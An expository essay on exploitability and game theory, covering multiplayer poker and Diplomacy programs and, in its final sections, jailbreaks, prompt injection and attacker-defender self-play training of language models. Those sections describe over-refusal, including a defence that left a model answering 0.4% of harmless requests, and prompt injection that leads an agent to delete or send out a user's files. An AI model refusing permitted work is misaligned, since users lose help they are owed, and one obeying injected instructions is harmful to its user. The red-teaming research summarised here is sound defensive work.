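Some of the guarantees also hold in a *polymatrix game*, which is a network of two-player games. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it against every neighbour at once and receives the sum of the payoffs. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues show that if the payoffs of all the players add up to zero, the game can be rewritten so that the two players' payoffs in each pairing have a fixed sum, without changing anyone's total payoff.

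In these games, a linear program can find an equilibrium efficiently, and the average strategies from low-regret self-play approach one. A coalition also gains nothing from coordinating through a shared coin flip, because the player's total payoff is the sum of its results against each opponent, and each opponent can minimise its part without knowing what the others are doing. The odd-one-out game can't be split this way, because what a player gains from matching one opponent depends on what the other opponent does.

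But an equilibrium strategy in a polymatrix game may still be unsafe. Cai and colleagues give an example in which player A always shows heads, while B and C choose freely. A wins 1 from B if they match and loses 1 to B if they don't. B wins 1 from C if they match and loses 1 to C if they don't. In one equilibrium, B shows tails and C shows heads, so A loses 1, B breaks even and C wins 1.

B can now switch to heads without doing worse, since it loses 1 to A but wins 1 from C. C then loses 1 instead of winning 1. C could have guaranteed an average of 0 by tossing a coin, but it doesn't do that in any equilibrium of this game, because B's best reply would be to show tails, and C would then do better by always showing heads.

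MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, identify the missing condition, which they call *subgame stability*. It requires the equilibrium strategies to be close to an equilibrium in each pairing taken separately. The example above fails this condition because B could do much better against C alone by showing heads. B is indifferent only because it also plays against A.

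MacQueen and Wright also allow for games that are only approximately polymatrix. Let $\delta$ be the most that any player's payoff differs from its payoff in some zero-sum polymatrix game, and let $\gamma$ be the most that anyone could gain in a single pairing by changing strategy. If a game with $n$ players meets these conditions, a strategy learned through low-regret self-play can do worse against new opponents than against its training partners by at most

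$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are zero, so the bound reduces to the familiar guarantee. The bound assumes that the new opponents don't coordinate their random choices.

They tested the idea on a three-player version of Leduc hold'em. Strategies learned by CFR+ averaged $\delta = 0.009$ and $\gamma = 0.004$, which gives a bound of about 0.026. When they played these strategies against each other, the largest drop averaged about two-fifths of the bound. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play tends to produce private conventions.

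MacQueen and Wright conjecture that hold'em resembles Leduc in this respect, which would explain Pluribus's success, but the full game is too large for them to check. Their Leduc figures also cover only the part of the game that CFR+ strategies reach, and the opponents were other CFR+ strategies. An opponent trained to do damage could steer play outside that part, where the approximation might be poor.

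### Treating a coalition as one player

A designer who fears collusion can assume the worst case, in which all the opponents act as a single player. The game then has two sides with opposite interests, and if the opponents can coordinate their random choices, the minimax theorem applies again. In the odd-one-out game, the value for the lone player is −1. Relative to this value, random play has exploitability 0, while always choosing heads has exploitability 1, because two opponents who both show tails together win 2 from it every round.

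A team can coordinate without communicating during the game. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describes a team that writes several joint plans in advance, seals them in envelopes and uses a shared signal, such as a clock, to decide which one to open. Computing the best strategy is easiest if the team members can talk privately throughout the game, since they then act as one player and CFR works as usual. It can be much harder if they can only agree on plans beforehand, because each member still acts on different hidden information.

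The same reasoning applies when the designer is responsible for the team, such as several programs that face one adversary. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduces *team-maxmin* strategies, which are the best such a team can do without a shared source of randomness. Each member randomises independently, and the team picks the probabilities that give it the best result against an adversary who knows them.

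In Farina's example, two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the teammates choose heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the opponent picks whichever side is worse for them, and they can guarantee

$$\max_{x,y}\, \min\{\,xy,\; (1-x)(1-y)\,\} = \tfrac14,$$

by each tossing a fair coin. With a shared coin that the opponent can't see, they always match each other and win half the time. So the shared coin doubles what the team can guarantee.

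Team-maxmin strategies are part of a Nash equilibrium, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that no other equilibrium is better for the team. Other equilibria can be much worse, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one member changing strategy alone. But *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that team-maxmin strategies are hard to compute or even approximate. A designer whose programs can share a secret random signal should therefore usually let them do so, since this can raise the team's guaranteed payoff and often makes the strategy easier to compute.

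### Testing a three-player program

Dewey and colleagues chose Liar's Poker for their program, Solly, because every player stays involved until the end of the round. In their small three-player version, each player holds three digits between 1 and 3. On each turn, a player either bids on how many times a digit appears across all the hands or challenges the last bid. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can let the bid stand or replace it once with a higher one. The final bidder wins 1 from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays 1 to each if it wasn't.

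Solly learned through self-play, using an algorithm developed for the Stratego program DeepNash. It won an average of 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands against pairs of expert human players, with a standard error of 0.15, so the match doesn't show which side was stronger.

Dewey and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Solly by training a new program to win as much as possible against two fixed copies of it. This exploiter won about 1 unit per round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. As with any trained exploiter, the 0.25 is only a lower bound on what an opponent could win.

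This test measures how much one opponent can win from two copies of Solly, but not how much two opponents could win from one copy. In the odd-one-out game, random play would get a perfect score on the same test, because a single exploiter facing two random players wins nothing on average. Yet two exploiters facing one random player win 1 per round between them. The exploiter also tries to increase its own winnings, which in a three-player game is not the same as increasing Solly's losses. An opponent willing to give up some profit, perhaps to help a partner, might do more harm.

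Dewey and colleagues observed something like collusion when Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers think that each copy bid honestly and assumed the other bids were honest, so the copy that bid later learned a lot about the other's hand. Most of the winner's profit came from the other copy, so the result is weak evidence of how much a deliberate partnership could take from Solly.

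A direct test would train two exploiters together against one fixed copy of Solly and reward both for its losses. The testers would first have to decide what information the exploiters may share. If the exploiters can see each other's digits, as when one person runs two accounts, a single program can control both seats and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. If they can only agree on a plan beforehand, the training problem is harder, and a failure to find an exploit would be less reassuring.

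## Games in which the players also gain by cooperating

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by treating the other as an enemy, because no arrangement would leave both better off. In most other dealings, both sides can gain by cooperating. A buyer and a seller, for example, can both end up worse off if they fail to reach a deal. A system designed only to be hard to exploit may miss most of what it could have earned in such dealings.

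### The prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and its NashConv is zero. Defecting is also the maximin strategy, and it guarantees at least 1. Yet two players who defect earn 1 each, compared with 3 each if they both cooperate. Mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 4, because each player could gain 2 by switching to defection.

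The regret-minimising methods that worked in poker also lead to defection here. Calculating regret assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the player did. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player's regret is 200, because defecting every time against the same cooperative moves would have earned 500 instead of 300. But a partner who was paying attention would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) develops other measures of regret for opponents who remember the whole history of play.

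Language models can learn to defect in the same way. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player games, rewarding each player only for its own results. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. The models began with cooperative habits from their earlier training, but in all three games their average rewards ended up at the level of greedy play.

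### Tit-for-tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player can cooperate and still limit the damage from a partner who doesn't. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It earns 3 per round with a partner who always cooperates.

Tit-for-tat earns less than the security level of 1 only when it cooperates and the opponent defects, which pays it 0. It then defects until the opponent cooperates again, and in that round it earns 5. So before the opponent can inflict a second 0, tit-for-tat must first have earned a 5. If $n_0$ and $n_5$ are the numbers of rounds that pay 0 and 5, then $n_0 \le n_5 + 1$, and the total over $T$ rounds is at least

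$$T - n_0 + 4n_5 \;\ge\; T - 1 + 3n_5 \;\ge\; T - 1.$$

Tit-for-tat therefore falls at most 1 point below the security level in total, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten million. These are the totals over ten rounds for the strategy named in each row:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection | Against constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
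| **Constant cooperation** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If every opponent plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection, tit-for-tat scores 16 more than constant defection against the first kind and 1 less against the second. It does better on average unless more than 94% of opponents are defectors. Constant defection is the best strategy against partners who always cooperate, so a system that never retaliates gives others a reason to exploit it.

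Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, asked how far an opponent can get ahead of a tit-for-tat player, even an opponent who knows the rule and plans indefinitely far ahead. They proved that in a symmetric two-player game, the lead can never exceed the largest payoff gap possible in a single round if and only if the game is an *exact potential game*. In such a game, the opponent's lead from one round can be written as $f(x) - f(y)$, where $x$ is the opponent's action, $y$ is the tit-for-tat player's action, and $f$ gives each action a fixed score. Because $y$ is always the opponent's previous action, nearly everything cancels when the leads are added up:

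$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[ f(x_t) - f(y_t) \right] = f(x_T) - f(y_0).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, $f$ is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so the opponent can never lead by more than 5. The result covers every symmetric game with two actions per player, as well as standard economic models of competing firms and shared resources. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) extends it to games with more than two players and gives the condition on payoffs under which a player who copies one opponent cannot fall far behind that opponent, whatever the others do.

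### What the bound depends on

Tit-for-tat protects a player only in games where copying the opponent works as a punishment. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors beats tit-for-tat in every round after the first.

Tit-for-tat may be unsafe even when an opponent can't get far ahead of it. Duersch and colleagues use the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. An opponent can lead a tit-for-tat player by at most 3. But if the opponent always goes straight, the tit-for-tat player also goes straight from the second round on and earns 0 each time, when swerving would have guaranteed 1, so its shortfall from the security level grows without limit. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because the move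 that punishes the opponent is also the safest move.

The player must also be able to see what the opponent did. If a tit-for-tat player mistakes one defection in ten for cooperation, an opponent who always defects can take an extra point from it every ten rounds indefinitely. Mistakes also hurt players who both mean to cooperate. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

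Finally, the same opponent has to come back. A tit-for-tat player who meets 1,000 strangers once each can end up 1,000 points below the security level. A partner also has less reason to cooperate if the relationship may end soon. Let $\delta$ be the chance of another round after each one. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$, always defecting earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns $5/(1-\delta^2)$. Cooperation is the best of these only if $\delta$ is at least 2/3.

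Tit-for-tat also suits some partners better than others. Suppose one partner will cooperate forever if the player's first move is A and never if it is B, while another does the reverse. Whichever move the player makes first, one of them will never cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) shows that in some repeated games, no strategy can reliably learn to cooperate with partners who adapt.

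### Equilibrium search in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Many games end in a draw, and a common scoring rule then gives each player a share proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The shares add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

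The seven players in Diplomacy cannot all gain at once, but two neighbours can gain together at the expense of the rest. Players usually have to cooperate, because all units are equally strong and an attack on a defended province needs the support of another unit, which may belong to a different player. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, so an ally can turn on a partner without warning. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

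In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) applied regret matching, the rule used in counterfactual regret minimisation, to this version. They trained a network on 46,148 games from a public website to imitate human players. Each turn, their program SearchBot takes the most likely orders for every player from this network and searches for an approximate equilibrium among them. It assumes that everyone will play like the network from the next turn on. Regret matching is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in a seven-player game, but SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on the website and ranked 17th out of 901 players.

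Gray and colleagues wanted to know whether this success would last. If a program became common, they argued, people might learn to exploit its style, and a highly exploitable program could then start to do badly. They invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play, one at a time, against six copies of the same program, for 35 games against each of three programs. The experts averaged 39.1% against an earlier program called DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation network without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. With each country, they played SearchBot last, so they had already practised against the other two.

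A trained exploiter did much better than the experts. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so Gray and colleagues trained the exploiter against a faster network that imitated it. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of this imitator, and at least 54% against the network that imitated humans. SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitator, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. As with the Go programs, experts' failure to find a weakness in a few dozen games did not mean that a longer search would fail.

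### Few-shot exploitability

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues tried to measure how quickly an opponent could find a weakness. Their exploiter improves its play one turn at a time. It samples possible orders for itself and for the other six players, then chooses its own orders with the best average result, as estimated by a neural network.

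In the strongest attack, the exploiter could use the tested program's move suggestions and estimates of who was winning. In the test of *few-shot exploitability*, the exploiter got only a few samples of how the program might move. The exploiter's own possible orders came from a network that imitated humans, and its estimates of who was winning came from a separately trained program. This was meant to resemble a person who has seen the program play only a little, since people had been able to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after a few games.

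Few-shot exploitability fell during training, meaning that the programs became harder to exploit after brief exposure to them. But the strongest exploiters, which had full knowledge of the programs, still won 48% of the time, and this changed little during training. Few-shot exploitability may be more relevant for a program that meets each opponent only a few times, though a low value is less reassuring if opponents can share what they learn.

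### Conventions that only some players share

SearchBot and the programs that Anthony and colleagues trained all started from human games. In purely competitive games, programs have become superhuman through self-play alone. But when players need to cooperate, self-play can teach a program a way of cooperating that nobody else uses.

In the matching game, two players earn 1 only if both choose A or both choose B. A program that trains against copies of itself may settle on A. It then earns 1 with every copy but nothing with a partner who has settled on B. More self-play won't help, because nothing in the game indicates which option people use.

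Diplomacy has many choices of this kind. If two allies attack together, they have to agree on which unit moves and which one supports it, and the support fails unless the two orders match. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether self-play could handle such choices. They trained a program called DORA with no human data, first on a two-player version, France against Austria, and then on the full game.

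In the two-player version, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But an exploiter that started from DORA's own networks won 90.5% of games against it, much as the adversaries had beaten KataGo.

In the seven-player version, DORA's results depended on who else was playing. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, which is below average, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA that differed only in its random seed. When one copy of either DORA played six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%, evidently because each had learned its own way of cooperating.

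Gray and colleagues tested SearchBot by having one outsider play against six copies of it. The same test would have been misleading for DORA. Outsiders scored between 0% and about 8% against six DORAs, so DORA would have looked very hard to exploit. But the test measures how well an outsider does in a group of DORAs, and a deployed program is more likely to be the outsider itself.

Starting from human games helped a great deal. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program with much the same method, but it began with networks that imitated humans and kept choosing among orders that the human-trained network suggested. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots and 3.2% against six DORAs.

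### Staying close to human play

The next step was to keep the program near human habits throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this with a penalty for departing from human play. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would choose action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the average score the action leads to, then a player with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ chooses it with probability

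$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the player close to human habits, and a small one makes the player pick whatever scores best. Suppose that in some position people support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that attacking would raise the final score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player attacks 12% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it attacks 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ it almost always attacks.

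The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$, but chooses nearly all of its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$. It therefore searches for the move that does best if the others play roughly as people do. It also trains through self-play under the same assumption, so it learns to judge positions by how people are likely to continue from them.

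Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, a program trained to play the best response to a network that imitates humans.

| Program | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular players |
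|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 23% | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so we can't tell from the tournament whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. DORA's lower score is less likely to be due to chance.

Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One thought DORA failed to allow for "vindictiveness", because it kept playing as if a rival would not attack. Another saw DORA attack too many players at once without accounting for how they would turn against it. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with, but one added that Diplodocus-Low's reasons for changing sides were predictable and therefore "potentially exploitable".

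### Cicero and its hidden identity

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their agreements are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Meta's program Cicero, which played this version in 2022. Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation so far, using the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus. It then plans its own moves, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would reveal too much to an enemy.

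When another player makes a promise, Cicero considers how people usually act after such a message and whether the player would gain by breaking the promise. It doesn't try to detect lies directly. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England, which agreed on condition that France moved its armies out of two provinces. Cicero withdrew a fleet as a step towards the truce but kept the armies in place because moving them would have left it too vulnerable. This kind of check reduces the harm a dishonest partner can do but doesn't guarantee a limit on that harm.

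Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing against a program. The website had a general notice about AI research, but the researchers did not tell players about Cicero in individual games.

In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for not telling players during the experiments that Cicero was a program. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected that people would treat a known program differently, which would make the comparison unfair. Several players in their earlier no-press experiments had said they tried to identify the program in order to attack it. After the experiments, the researchers told all participants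 about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their games.

Hiding Cicero's identity was a reasonable way to measure how well it negotiates with people who think it is human. But the argument from poker is about opponents who know they are facing a program, as the professionals who played Libratus did. Cicero's opponents did not know this, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. Some players had earlier tried to single out a program, which suggests that some people would have looked for such weaknesses if they could.

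The programs' planning also relies on anonymity. Diplodocus plans as if the other players don't know which type of player it is and will therefore treat it like any other. In a game among strangers, people may hesitate to betray a neighbour who might hold a grudge. If they knew that the neighbour was a program that reconsidered its alliances every turn, as one expert thought Diplodocus-Low did, they might expect less retaliation for betraying it. None of these tournaments tested what would happen if players knew this.

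### Cooperation with bounded losses

People who favour low exploitability can accept all of this and still insist on limiting how much a partner who only pretends to cooperate can gain at the system's expense. A system that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning effort set low, was too cooperative in their games, and that greedy models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could exploit it.

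The objection is sound, but it doesn't require giving up cooperation. In many repeated games, a player can decide in advance the most it is willing to lose in total, $B$. Let $v$ be the player's security level and $m$ the lowest payoff in the game. The player tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below $v$ per round played. It cooperates as long as one more round at $m$ would keep this shortfall within $B$, and otherwise plays its maximin strategy. Its expected total payoff over $T$ rounds is then at least $Tv - B$, whatever the partner does. The method resembles the one that Ganzfried and Sandholm use to exploit opponents safely, except that the player has to risk some of its own payoff before it has gained anything from the partner.

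This limit is weaker than it looks if the player counts past gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds of mutual cooperation put the player 200 points above the security level. A partner could then defect 200 times before the player lost those gains, and more times before the budget ran out. Tit-for-tat would stop cooperating after one defection. A designer worried about partners who build trust in order to abuse it should therefore also limit losses over short periods.

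Tit-for-tat risks little because a single betrayal leaves it only 1 point below the security level. If it could lose 1,000 points to one betrayal, no rule that reacts afterwards would be of much use. The players could sometimes split a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither has much at risk at any time. Where they can't, cooperation needs some other protection, such as an enforceable contract.

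Even a player who never falls below the security level may get a bad deal. Suppose a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma announces that it will defect every second round, and that it will defect forever if the player ever defects. A player who gives in earns 1.5 per round on average, while the partner earns 4. Refusing would earn only about 1 per round, so a player who looks only for the best response gives in, and this rewards the partner for making the threat.

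DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, call an algorithm *non-exploitable* if opponents have no incentive to use strategies that keep its payoff below some fair level. Their algorithm tries several methods, each suited to one class of opponent, and switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome if it detects evidence of exploitation. If an opponent is truly committed to a threat, a player who refuses to give in loses about half a point per round. Refusing benefits the player only if it deters such threats, which requires opponents to know about it, so in these games it helps the player if the opponent understands its strategy.

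Piche and colleagues tried to train language models to behave in a similar way. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how training rewards each action. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$. The new method uses

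$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$ gives less weight to rounds further in the past. If things have recently gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to return both good and bad treatment.

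They used this method in the same three games. In one, called Trust-and-Split, the players divide coins that are worth more to one of them than to the other, and who values them more can change from round to round. Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. If both players demand all of them, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other. If the player who values them less leaves them, the other gets 100. When the roles change at random, greedy players average 27.5 per round and cooperative ones 50. Each player knows only its own valuation until the round is over, so to cooperate, the players have to tell each other the truth beforehand.

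The trained models earned more together than those that learned through ordinary reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues also froze one of their models and trained a greedy opponent against it. The opponent failed to exploit the model and learned to cooperate instead. This is a better test than a match against a fixed set of partners, but it gives no worst-case bound like the one for tit-for-tat. A longer search might find a way to exploit the model.

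## Language models and agents facing attackers

The argument from poker assumes that the designer has modelled the game people actually play. This is especially hard to achieve for systems that read ordinary language, because an attacker can write anything, while a poker opponent can only fold, call or raise.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as give instructions for making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user, for example by deleting the user's files or sending them to a stranger.

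### Adversarial training as a game

A common defence against manipulated inputs is *adversarial training*. The designer finds inputs that fool the current model, trains the model to handle them correctly, and repeats. The aim is to solve a minimax problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, $w$ is the model's adjustable numbers and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is. The attacker picks the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, and the designer picks the model that does best under such attacks. If the attacker's gain equals the model's loss, this is a two-player zero-sum game.

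Adversarial training can fail even when the designer has listed the attacker's options correctly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove this for a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and that one feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1. Training can then go like this:

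1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because high values suggest class +1.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. The averages are now −0.01 and 0.01.
3. The designer retrains the classifier on the altered data, and the weight becomes negative.
4. The attacker shifts the feature the other way, which makes the averages 0.03 and −0.03. After retraining, the weight is positive again.

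The two sides can cycle through strategies forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle if there are enough features of this kind and the training penalises large weights strongly enough.

Yet the game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium classifier is robust. In equilibrium the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes. The feature then does not help tell the classes apart, so the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker has no reason to change the shift, because a feature with no weight cannot affect the answer. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores every feature the attacker can cancel out.

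For this kind of classifier, the designer can find the equilibrium directly, because there is a formula for the worst attack. Substituting it into the minimax problem gives

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A unit of weight on the example feature improves the classifier's margin by 0.01 on average but costs 0.02 under attack, so the best weight is zero.

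Balcan and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features like this one and a single strong feature. The strong feature matched the correct answer 70% of the time, and the attacker could not cancel it out. Alternating between attack and defence produced a classifier that was right 100% of the time on unaltered data and 0% of the time under attack. The direct method produced one that was right 70% of the time in both cases, so its robustness came with a loss of 30 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered data.

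In a second test, the classifiers had to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, the direct method scored about 80% under attack and the alternating method about 20%. But the two did about equally well when the designer adjusted the classifier only slightly in each round. Overreacting to the latest attack seems to be part of the problem with the alternating method. This fits Rudolph and colleagues' finding that the best methods in their games limited how far a strategy could move in one step.

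### How deployment differs from poker

Language models have no formula for the worst attack, and the game itself also differs from poker in several ways:

- Nobody can list the attacker's moves. A prompt can be any text in any language, and the attack can extend over a long conversation. An agent may also read files and web pages that an attacker has written.
- The attacker acts after the defence is fixed and can keep trying. A poker opponent pays for each failed bluff, but a failed prompt costs almost nothing. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.
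- The stakes are unequal. Someone who leaks private records for fun gains little and may do great harm. As with guarded targets, a defence that limits the attacker's gain may not limit the defender's loss.
- Legitimate users share the channel. A poker program can treat everyone at the table as an opponent. A language model receives honest and malicious requests in the same form, and blocking one kind can mean blocking the other.

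### The model that refuses everything

Because of these legitimate users, minimising worst-case harm is a bad objective on its own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a safety guarantee that illustrates this problem. In their game, an attacker sends a prompt and a defender replies. The defender scores −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a safe and useful answer, and the attacker tries to minimise this score.

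They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. If some prompt produced a harmful reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, but at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching strategies.

The proof works because the model can always refuse, but a model that refuses everything also meets the safety standard the proof establishes. If the attacker can send at least one request for which refusing is at least as good as any other reply, the value of the game is 0. A model that refuses everything guarantees 0, so its exploitability is zero even though it is useless.

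*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose to send. If a helpful answer to a harmless request scores higher than a refusal, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. The difficulty then moves to the scoring, because some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. If answering such a request is worth $g$ to an honest user and does harm $L$ when the user is malicious, the same calculation as for poker opponents shows that answering is worthwhile on average only if the share of malicious users is below $g/(g+L)$. When the harm is 99 times the benefit, that threshold is 1%.

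Excessive refusal also happens in practice. Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence that had almost eliminated harmful replies from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. With the defence, the model answered only 0.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, down from 92.4%.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a given request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender replies, and a separate classifier judges the exchange. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful content, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal.

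They trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, self-play reduced the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests from 74% to 37%, while hardly changing the share of harmless requests the model answered. Training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks reduced the success rate only to about 50%. Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of them, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of the time.

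The trained model did less well against an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation. This attacker's success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of one prompt and one reply, so it doesn't include multi-turn conversations.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to treating the game between attacker and defender as zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is useless to a real attacker. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker tries to get a helpful answer to a harmful request or to make the defender refuse a harmless one. They also use separate models for attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender.

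The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first column uses a fixed set of prompts. The other three each use an automated method that searches for attacks on the model being tested. Two of these methods write readable text, and the third searches for strings of characters that may look like nonsense.

| Model | Fixed prompts | First readable attack | Second readable attack | Unreadable strings |
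|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| **AdvGame** | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

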